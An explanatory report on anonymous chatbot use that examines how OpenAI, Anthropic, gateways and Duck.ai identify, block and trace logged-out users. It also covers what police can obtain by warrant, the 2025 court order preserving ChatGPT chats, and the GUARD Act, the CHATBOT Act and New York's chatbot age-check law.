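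OpenAI could match a plain hash of an email address to a ChatGPT account registered with that address, as advertising companies can with the addresses they know. Using a random code instead would prevent this.

#### From a delayed answer to a lost service

OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5, and its current instructions still describe them for that model. It can take action against one user or against the whole organisation that sends the requests:

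- **Delay:** OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If the answer passes, the user sees it a little late. If it fails, she sees nothing.
- **Block on one user:** if OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks the safety identifier, and later requests with that code return an error. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock a single identifier.
- **Loss of the whole service:** if an organisation's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

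OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers linked to risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so the tenant's eviction question shouldn't trigger a block. It also says the criteria may change.

OpenAI tells services to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. But if OpenAI blocks someone by mistake, the service can restore that person's access to the model only by giving them a new code, so it has to decide for itself which blocked users should get one.

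#### Why a session block falls on the relay

A block lasts only as long as the user keeps the same code. The table shows what a relay could send and the effect a block would have in each case. The IP address is a hypothetical option, which OpenAI doesn't suggest.

| Code for each user | What a block stops | Who else it may affect | What OpenAI can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI has no user code to block | Everyone, if OpenAI cuts off the relay | Nothing through a code |
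| Session identifier | The rest of one visit | Nobody directly | One visit |
| Random code in a cookie | One browser, until the user deletes the cookie | Others who use that browser | All visits with that cookie |
| Hash of an IP address | Everyone at that address | A household, or thousands of mobile users | All use from that address |
| Hash of an account | That account | Anyone who shares it | Everything the account holder asks |

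Suppose a relay has 500,000 visits a day and sends OpenAI a new session identifier for each. If one visit in 50,000 includes a seriously dangerous request, OpenAI might block ten identifiers a day. The blocks would be permanent, but each person could start a new visit with a new identifier.

All ten violations would still come from the relay's organisation. If the relay doubled in size, it would have 20 a day even though its users behaved no worse. OpenAI doesn't say how many violations it tolerates or whether that depends on the organisation's size.

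The relay therefore has a strong reason to filter prompts before OpenAI sees them. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with thousands of public users reported receiving a warning. The app hadn't sent every prompt through OpenAI's moderation tool because doing so slowed the app down. The developer planned to start checking every prompt and to ban repeat offenders, but expected the change to take more than 14 days.

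A relay may also refuse more than the provider would. Wrongly refusing the tenant's question annoys one user, but all the relay's users could lose access to the model if it misses enough dangerous requests. A relay has to read prompts to filter them. DuckDuckGo says it can't decrypt the audio in Duck.ai's voice chat, so OpenAI has to check what people say there.

### How gateways and Anthropic handle user codes

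Many developers reach AI models through a gateway, a service that connects one application to several model providers. The gateway may pass on a code for each of the application's users.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that developers can set one code, which the gateway forwards to OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic under each company's own field name. Vercel tells developers to use a random code or a hash, and to use a session identifier for people who aren't signed in.

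If one provider is unavailable and the request goes to another, the code is sent with it. Two providers could then hold the same code for one person and link their requests by comparing records. Vercel lets developers set separate codes for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would prevent a direct match.

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the gateway combines the developer's code for each user with other data into a hashed identity, which it passes on to the provider. It never forwards the original code. If the developer sends no code, all the application's users share one identity, so a provider that blocks one of them may block them all.

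This could affect anonymous services that use OpenRouter, such as the Open Anonymity Project's sample software. If its temporary keys all belonged to one OpenRouter account and its requests carried no user codes, one person's violation could get the other users blocked. Sending a new code with each key would reduce that risk, but OpenAI could then link requests made with the same key.

Anthropic gives its business customers similar advice. In Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, it recommends that they store an identifier with each request so that they can find the source of a violation later. They can choose whether to send user codes to Anthropic, and any they do send should be hashed. Anthropic also suggests that they:

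- consider requiring people to sign up before using Claude;
- warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules;
- consider having staff review flagged prompts.

Anthropic may suspend a customer that doesn't follow its terms and usage policy. It evidently doesn't require all customers to register their users, since it presents sign-up as something to consider and Duck.ai offers Claude models to people without accounts.

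### What DuckDuckGo can do to a Duck.ai user

Duck.ai's terms allow DuckDuckGo to block prompts and answers, and to suspend or end the access of users who break the rules. These rules follow the model providers' policies, which gives DuckDuckGo grounds to act against conduct that could lead a provider to cut off its access to their models. The terms don't specify whether DuckDuckGo or the provider runs the filters.

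The terms also make users responsible for DuckDuckGo's losses, including legal fees, if their use of Duck.ai leads to a claim against it. To recover the money, DuckDuckGo would have to identify the user. If it has kept no record connecting her to the chat, it may have to cover the losses itself.

DuckDuckGo doesn't disclose whether it sends OpenAI or any other provider a code for each user. It says in Duck.ai's privacy policy that it removes all metadata containing personal information, and the policy doesn't mention such a code. But a random session identifier might not count as personal information. It would also be compatible with DuckDuckGo's statement that nobody can tell who submitted a prompt, because it would link requests without naming anyone.

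Whether DuckDuckGo sends OpenAI a code affects both privacy and enforcement. If it sends none, OpenAI can't use a code to link the tenant's questions or to block a single Duck.ai user. If it sends a new one for each session, OpenAI can link the questions within a session and end that session's access to its models.

DuckDuckGo doesn't explain how it would recognise a suspended user either. It could block an IP address or a browser, but that might also shut out other people who share it. A paying subscriber is easier to suspend, because she would have to buy another subscription to get back in.

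Tinfoil runs some of Duck.ai's models in protected hardware, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI doesn't process the prompts that Duck.ai users send to this model, so it can't delay the answers or block those users. Tinfoil can't read the prompts. The only remaining restrictions are the model's own refusals and any filters that DuckDuckGo applies or that run inside the protected hardware.

### How much an account ban adds

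Banned users can also get around an account ban by registering again, although OpenAI says it may try to stop them. People disagree about how much harder it is to return when an account is required.

Brown and colleagues argue that accounts make misuse harder, because each new account takes effort and may require another payment method or phone number, and switching between accounts can look suspicious. They also point to a spying campaign in which people used Claude and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic connected the evidence across sessions and banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues suggest that companies may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain.

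The argument against restricting users who have no account is that organised groups already obtain accounts in large numbers. Khilar cites Anthropic's report that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were used to copy its models. Another operation forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Each account made about six requests a day, few enough to pass for an ordinary user.

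The two sides are partly talking about different people. Having to open a new account is a nuisance for someone acting alone but a small business expense for an organised group. Suppose a new account costs $2 to set up and the company bans it after 100 answers. The bans add 2 cents to the price of each answer. If the company required a payment card and each new account cost $50, the bans would add 50 cents. Blocking a logged-out session adds almost nothing, because the user can start another one nearly for free.

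Better detection has a similar effect. If the company banned the $2 account after ten answers instead of 100, the bans would add 20 cents to the price of each answer instead of 2 cents. An account can help detection by giving the company a longer history to examine, unless the person spreads the requests over many accounts.

An account also lets the company warn the user and hear an appeal, but the user may still not get a useful explanation. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described receiving an automated warning over what they considered ordinary business software. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI's reply didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved.

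A blocked logged-out user may have no way to appeal. In the European Economic Area, DuckDuckGo lets Duck.ai users complain by email under the EU's Digital Services Act. But a user contesting a block would probably have to describe the conversation, and her email could link her to a chat that had been anonymous.

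## Tracing an anonymous conversation to a person

A company can refuse, slow or block a user without learning who the user is, but police investigating a threat need a name. If the sender didn't type a name or register with one, police usually have to combine the chatbot company's records with an internet provider's, and then work out who was at the keyboard.

### From a log entry to a name

Suppose someone types a threat into ChatGPT while logged out. Technical records could lead to the sender in three steps:

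1. **The chatbot company** finds the conversation in its log, with the IP address it came from and the time.
2. **The internet provider** that holds this address looks up which subscriber had it at that moment, and gives the police a name and a street address.
3. **The police** establish who in the household was typing. They might search a laptop for a copy of the chat, or check who was at home.

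The third step is necessary because the internet provider's records identify only the subscriber, the person who pays for the connection. If the tenant pays the bill but her partner typed the threat, the records identify the tenant.

Tracing can fail at either of the first two steps if the chatbot company has deleted the conversation or the internet provider has deleted its record of who used the address.

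A shared address can also make the second step fail. When a mobile network puts 1,000 subscribers behind one address, it tells their connections apart by port, a number between 0 and 65,535 attached to each connection. To identify one subscriber, the network needs the address, the port and the exact time, because it may soon give the same port to someone else. If the chatbot company logged only the address, the network can at best list everyone who was using it.

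A VPN adds another company to the chain, and the police have to ask it which customer was using the address. If the VPN company kept no record, the police can't identify the user this way. A privacy relay has the same effect. For a Duck.ai chat, the model provider's records lead to DuckDuckGo, which doesn't save users' IP addresses alongside their chats.

An account can make most of these steps unnecessary, because OpenAI may be able to supply the holder's name, email address and payment details. If the holder gave a false name and never paid, the police still need an IP address, but they may have many to choose from. If the holder used a VPN on every visit but one, the IP address from that visit can lead the police to their home connection.

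### What OpenAI requires from the police

OpenAI requires at least a subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge, before it gives US authorities information such as a user's name. It requires a warrant, which a judge must approve, before it hands over prompts and answers (OpenAI, 2026).

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that US law requires a warrant too. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of electronic communications, and Pfefferkorn argues that this includes chatbot conversations even if the user isn't communicating with another person. For more than 20 years, according to Pfefferkorn, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as a communication and search terms as its contents. Courts had not yet tested the argument on chatbots when Pfefferkorn made it in March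 2026.

OpenAI's policy on disclosing user data fits logged-out chats poorly. A request must identify the account and a time period, and the policy has no instructions for describing a conversation that belongs to no account. OpenAI also promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. But it has no email address for a logged-out user, who would probably never find out and so couldn't ask a court to stop the disclosure.

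Police can ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain a warrant. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant.

Private parties to a lawsuit can also seek chats. If the tenant and her partner went to court over custody of a child, his lawyer might send OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI may object if the lawyer hasn't first tried to get the chats from the tenant herself through the court case (OpenAI, 2026). A logged-out chat gives her some protection, because the lawyer would have to know it existed and show OpenAI which chat was hers.

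#### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI have grown quickly. The table combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with figures from its *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026. "Content" means prompts, answers and files.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
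| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794, but it remains small for a service with a billion weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI can report only as a range. The range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

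Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same six months. It provided data for both of the content requests and for 7 of the 20 non-content requests.

OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed and has no category for logged-out use, so its figures don't show whether any government has requested or obtained a logged-out chat.

### The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user

In the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, investigators identified the account by what its owner had asked. heise's *Precedent* reports that US Homeland Security investigators had been looking since 2019 for the administrator of at least 15 darknet forums with child sexual abuse material. The forums ran on Tor, which hides its users' IP addresses, so the investigators couldn't start from one.

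An undercover agent got to know the administrator in one of the forums. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. He also copied out a humorous poem, in the style of Donald Trump, about loving the song "Y.M.C.A."

The investigators put this text in their warrant application. They asked OpenAI for the names, addresses, payment data and other conversations connected with the account, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public.

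heise's headline credits ChatGPT data with identifying the administrator, but its article reports that investigators didn't need the data in the end. He had told the agent that he was undergoing medical examinations, had lived in Germany for seven years and had a father who had served in Afghanistan. These details led to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. The prompts served to locate an account, and the facts he volunteered about himself served to identify him.

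OpenAI can apparently search its stored conversations for specific text, at least those linked to an account. If it can do the same for logged-out chats, the search would produce an IP address and a time, and the police would still have to ask the internet provider which customer had that address.

#### Searching for everyone who asked a question

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, because long and unusual answers were very unlikely to match more than one account. If police instead requested the names of everyone who had asked a common question, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for calling the police, they might receive the names of thousands of people they had no reason to suspect.

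Lawyers call such a demand a reverse warrant, because it starts with a search term or a place instead of a suspect. These warrants could become common, judging by Google's experience. After Google began complying with warrants for everyone who had been near a certain place, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

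OpenAI could reject such a warrant under its rule that a request must identify the account unambiguously. It is unknown whether OpenAI would do so, or whether a judge would agree. The Supreme Court took up location warrants in *Chatrie* in 2026, but Pfefferkorn doubted beforehand that any ruling would settle the question for chatbots.

In a more conventional case, the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The agency already knew who he was and could specify the account.

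### When a company contacts the police

A chatbot company may also contact the police before anyone asks it for data. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided not to contact them.

#### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent intentions. Employees reviewed and banned the account. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), they also considered telling the police but decided the conversations didn't justify it.

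On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that the victims were the killer's mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher. OpenAI then contacted the Canadian police with information about the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today.

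The letter also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's checks for returning banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the killer's name became public.

A name therefore led to an account, the reverse of the three steps above. A name would probably not have helped OpenAI find logged-out chats, because there would have been no registration details to match it against. But the inability to identify the user was not the main failure in this case, since OpenAI had an account it could have reported eight months before the shooting and its staff judged the evidence insufficient.

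#### OpenAI's criteria and its 200 referrals

OpenAI described its current procedure in April 2026. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't specified a target, method and time.

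On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced in a post that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or about two a day (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. OpenAI also didn't separate referrals involving accounts from those involving logged-out use. It has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these numbers.

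OpenAI's post linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals help. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI passed on the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

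Going by those dates, the arrest was around 20 June, so this referral probably isn't one of the 200. The report doesn't mention what identified the farmer. Two months of conversation would have been easy to collect from an account, but a logged-out user can keep only one conversation at a time.

The same procedure could flag a logged-out chat, but staff might see one alarming conversation without the user's chats from the weeks before, which would make it harder to tell a real plan from fiction. If they referred it to the police, the police would receive an IP address instead of a name and would first have to ask the internet provider whose connection it was.

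### How a court can override deletion

Tracing depends on what data a company still has, and a court can order it to keep data it has promised to delete. A court ordered OpenAI to do this in 2025, in a copyright case unrelated to identifying users.

The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They also accused it of letting people read those articles through ChatGPT without paying, and argued that these people were likely to delete their chats afterwards. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But on 13 May she ordered it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

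OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence that anyone was deleting chats to hide copying. It added that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

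#### Which chats the order covered

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025) listed the services affected: ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The order didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI never stored their prompts and so had nothing to preserve.

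The order almost certainly covered logged-out chats, although neither it nor Lightcap's list mentions them. In its objection, OpenAI wrote that it was preserving the text of prompts and answers from "ChatGPT Consumer", which it described as a service that anyone can use "for free and without a login".

The order may also have covered some Duck.ai chats. In March 2025, DuckDuckGo's terms allowed model providers to keep chats for up to 30 days. If OpenAI stored Duck.ai prompts that summer, the order would have required it to keep them, though they would not have included users' IP addresses.

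#### When it ended

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts connected with website domains listed by the publishers.

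A user in the United States who deleted a chat in June 2025 could reasonably have believed it was gone by August, but OpenAI still had it when the court order to preserve chats for a copyright case ended. According to OpenAI's page on the order, updated that October, only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. A criminal warrant is also a legal obligation, so the police might be able to obtain chats that OpenAI kept only because of the copyright case.

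In November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations. These came from the tens of billions of chats it had kept in the ordinary way, so any one chat was unlikely to be included. OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing identifying details. Wang considered this and a court order restricting the use of the data enough to protect users' privacy. Experiments on prompts and interviews suggest that some authors might still be recognisable from their subjects and style.

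After the judge's order, OpenAI's promise to delete chats after 30 days no longer protected users, but zero data retention still did, because OpenAI had no stored chats to keep. A court might order a relay to start recording its users' IP addresses, but that would go further than ordering OpenAI to keep files it already had.

### What happens to a flagged image on Duck.ai

The contractor that checks uploads to Duck.ai for child sexual abuse material doesn't get the user's IP address. In some cases the model provider also checks the uploads, according to DuckDuckGo. Only flagged files are kept, and they are reported to the authorities.

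DuckDuckGo doesn't disclose how the contractor recognises such material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes two common methods. One compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images, and works even if someone has resized or compressed the picture. The other uses a classifier to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

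The check also covers uploads to the Tinfoil models, but not typed prompts or the models' answers, so a written threat wouldn't trigger it.

#### What a report without an identity can lead to

OpenAI's guide advises developers to connect every upload to a user. It also advises them to include as much information as possible when they report abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, to help find the right police force and the suspect. Its examples include IP addresses and device identifiers, neither of which Duck.ai's contractor receives.

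It does receive the file, and a photograph taken with a phone may contain the time, the coordinates and the model of the phone, unless some program has removed them. The picture may also show a child whom investigators recognise, a school uniform or a view from a window. A report on a new picture could therefore help the police find a child in danger, and perhaps, through the child, whoever took the picture.

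A copy of an old and widely shared picture is much less useful, because it shows little more than that somebody using Duck.ai had it. DuckDuckGo could in principle record the IP address of an upload when the contractor flags it, since its own servers are handling both at the time. The company doesn't say on its pages whether it does this, who files the report or how many reports there have been.

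According to its published figures, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 200 referrals for violence in the following quarter. It doesn't say how many of the reports concerned people without an account.

### One threat sent by four routes

In this example, a man types that he will shoot his former manager on Saturday and gives her full name. He uses his own laptop and home connection without a VPN, and the police start looking for records a week later. The table shows what they could expect to find.

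| Route | Who could notice the threat | What probably exists a week later | Whom a warrant could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with an account | OpenAI | The chat, registration details and IP addresses | The account holder |
| ChatGPT, logged out | OpenAI | Probably the chat, an IP address and the time | The internet subscriber |
| Duck.ai with an OpenAI model | DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, while they process it | Possibly nothing at either company; a copy on his laptop | Nobody, unless the police already suspect him |
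| Duck.ai with a Tinfoil model | Possibly DuckDuckGo | Billing data at Tinfoil; a copy on his laptop | Nobody, unless the police already suspect him |

If he had an account, OpenAI's staff could read his earlier chats and see whether he had been planning this for weeks. A named target and a date would probably meet the criteria for a referral. If he deleted the chat at once, OpenAI might still have it after a week, because it allows itself 30 days to erase deleted chats. If the police sent a preservation request in time, OpenAI would keep the chat while they obtained a warrant. They would still have to prove that he typed the message, not someone else who knew his password.

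If the user was logged out, the same automated systems could flag the message, but staff would see little besides that one conversation. OpenAI publishes no retention period for logged-out chats, so the text might be deleted within a week. If it was kept, the police could take the IP address to the user's internet provider. If the user lived with two other people, the police would then have three possible authors.

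When someone uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through Duck.ai, OpenAI receives the message from DuckDuckGo's IP address. OpenAI's automated checks might flag the message, and if OpenAI alerted the police, it could give them the text but not the sender's IP address. OpenAI should no longer have the message after a week, unless it relied on the 30-day limit or the safety exception in DuckDuckGo's terms. If the user chose Claude instead, Anthropic could keep the chat to combat malicious use. A warrant served on DuckDuckGo wouldn't produce the user's IP address if the company handles it as promised.

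Tinfoil can't read the threat if he sends it to gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that run in protected hardware. The model may refuse to help him, but that wouldn't alert anyone. DuckDuckGo's servers may be able to read the message in transit and could block it. Tinfoil would have only a billing record of the request.

On both Duck.ai routes, the best evidence is on the man's laptop, where Duck.ai saves chats by default. The police can search it only once they have a reason to suspect him. If OpenAI had passed on the text, the police could warn the manager and ask her who might want to hurt her. Her answer might identify him without a log. If he used the Tinfoil model, the police may have no text to show her, because perhaps nobody but him read it.

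## Age checks and laws that would require accounts

A company that has to protect children needs to know only whether a user is an adult, whereas police tracing a threat need a name. The signals a logged-out visitor leaves are poor evidence of age. An IP address leads to a household, where a parent and a child may share a laptop and its cookies. A browser fingerprint describes the machine rather than the person using it. What a user types sometimes suggests an age, such as a request for help with eighth-grade homework, but a parent or teacher might ask the same thing.

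If a company only asks for a birth date, a child can type a false one. Stronger checks use an identity document, an image of the user's face or another company's records. The company then has to store the result, which is easiest with an account.

### How OpenAI estimates age

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether accounts on its consumer plans belong to people under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and any age they have stated.

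If the estimate suggests the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections. The user gets an email and can correct a mistake by verifying her age through a company called Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that estimates can change, so OpenAI may move an adult to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

Most of these signals depend on a history, which a logged-out visitor doesn't have. Suppose a program had to judge the ages of 1,000 logged-out visitors, 100 of them minors, from one conversation each. If it flagged 80 of the minors and a tenth of the adults, 90 of the 170 people flagged would be adults.

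Adults can correct the mistake there only if they have an account, because they have to sign in to verify their age. Even if OpenAI let logged-out users verify their age, it could store the result only in their browsers, so they would have to verify again after clearing their cookies.

OpenAI instead restricts the service for every logged-out visitor. It blocked more kinds of content for them in 2024, and it now shows them only advertisements suitable for all audiences. The tenant doesn't have to prove her age, but she gets a service designed with children in mind.

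### The GUARD Act

As first written, the GUARD Act would have ended logged-out access to chatbots in the United States. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. It would have required every AI chatbot user to have an account and companies to freeze existing accounts until their holders proved their age.

The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill, then approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the age checks now apply only to companion chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) shows both versions, with the original struck out. Some coverage missed the change, including IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), which still reported that anyone who wanted to use a chatbot would have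 to prove their age.

| | Original bill, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account | Anyone using an AI chatbot | Anyone using an "AI companion" |
| Existing accounts | Companies freeze them until the holder verifies her age | The same, for AI companions only |
| Examples of acceptable proof | Government ID | Government ID, or bank, device or app-store records based on verified ID |
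| Typing a birth date | Not enough | Not enough on its own |
| Sharing an IP address or device identifier with a verified adult | Doesn't count as proof | Doesn't count as proof |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under the rule on shared addresses, one person's age check doesn't cover the rest of the household. If the tenant's partner had verified his age, a company couldn't assume that the tenant or a teenager in the next room was an adult just because they used the same connection.

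#### Whether ChatGPT is an "AI companion"

The committee's definition covers a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in one of two ways. The first is showing lasting affection or responding to the user's emotional disclosures. The second is playing a persistent character and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

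An answer about eviction law does neither. But if the tenant adds that she is frightened of her partner, a sympathetic reply might count as an emotional interaction. A logged-out chat can hardly sustain a relationship, because it ends with the session. It is unclear, though, whether "sustained" also applies to "emotional interaction". With penalties of up to $250,000, a cautious company might require an account rather than try to decide whether the law applies.

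Other parts of the bill cover every public chatbot, with or without accounts. At the start of a conversation, a chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI and that it doesn't provide legal, medical, financial or psychological services. Companies could also be fined up to $250,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual conversations or pushes them towards suicide. A company that doesn't know its visitors' ages would therefore have good reason to be cautious about what its chatbot says to logged-out users.

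#### What it would mean for Duck.ai

The original bill applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, which might have included both DuckDuckGo and the model providers behind Duck.ai. The committee's version applies to whoever makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers, which for Duck.ai is DuckDuckGo. If Duck.ai counted as an AI companion, DuckDuckGo would have to create accounts and check ages, even though it runs none of the large models.

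It could still hide its users from the model providers. The bill doesn't require a real name on the account or a saved chat history. It also bars companies from sharing age-verification data with any other entity, apparently even a model provider.

But DuckDuckGo would need a lasting record of each user, partly because the bill requires companies to verify ages again periodically. It could use that record to enforce a ban, which it can hardly do now. The police could also request the record.

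#### Where the bill stands

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May. Senators hoped in November to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill, but the measure described in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) is a separate Hawley bill that would let more victims of abuse sue online platforms.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The GUARD Act has sponsors from both parties, so someone may well reintroduce it.

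### The CHATBOT Act

A rival bill from senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, relies on parents instead of compulsory age checks. As introduced, their *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or CHATBOT Act, requires a family account for children under 13 and a parent's consent before a teenager can open an account. With a family account, the parent can set time limits and read all of the child's conversations.

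These duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, or if a reasonable person would have known from the circumstances. The bill states that it doesn't require companies to verify users' ages or collect new data about them.

Its rules would affect logged-out children and teenagers differently. A company may not give someone it knows is under 13 access without a family account, so it would presumably have to cut off a logged-out visitor who mentions that she is in fourth grade. The consent rule for teenagers applies only when they create an account or profile, so a 15-year-old could avoid it by staying logged out.

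The Senate Commerce Committee replaced this text before sending the bill to the full Senate on 5 August, so the gap may have closed. The new version also requires reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

Companies may check ages even if the law doesn't require it. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects some operators to check ages under two other child-safety bills with similar disclaimers. The CHATBOT Act could have the same effect, because a company that wrongly treats a child as an adult may have to argue later that it couldn't have known the user's age.

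### New York's law

New York has gone further than Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a chatbot law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) regulates "covered AI companions", which it defines broadly as generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive answers in ordinary language. It exempts narrow tools, such as customer-service chatbots that can't discuss anything else. ChatGPT and Duck.ai appear to be covered, and DuckDuckGo would be responsible for Duck.ai because it provides the chatbot to users.

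Nobody needs an account. Instead, the law lists 12 "unsafe" features that a company may not offer to a user in New York until it has determined that she isn't a minor. They include:

- claiming to be human or to have emotions;
- flattering the user or offering personal opinions;
- encouraging her to keep the conversations secret;
- using personal or health information that she gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

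A logged-out user of unknown age can therefore keep chatting, but only with a version that lacks these features. The rule about earlier sessions changes little for her, because logged-out ChatGPT doesn't carry conversations over between sessions.

Other restrictions are harder to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, if a tenant asks a chatbot whether to move out or fight an eviction, it is unclear when advice becomes a personal opinion.

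A company that wants to offer the restricted features must give users a choice of age checks. Unless the state attorney general's regulations provide otherwise, at least one of them must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company can accept a user's own statement about her age only if she says she is a minor. After the check, the company must immediately delete the information it collected, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

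Most laws on companion chatbots protect minors only if the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. New York's law puts more of the burden on companies to check users' ages. It allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation but doesn't apply to users who are physically outside the state. Because a VPN can disguise a user's location, some companies may find it simpler to restrict the features for everyone.

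### Rules in other countries

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services that let users see pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from it, whether or not users have accounts. In a November 2024 letter, the regulator Ofcom explained that the act covers chatbots that search several websites, let users share what they generate with others, or can produce pornographic material.

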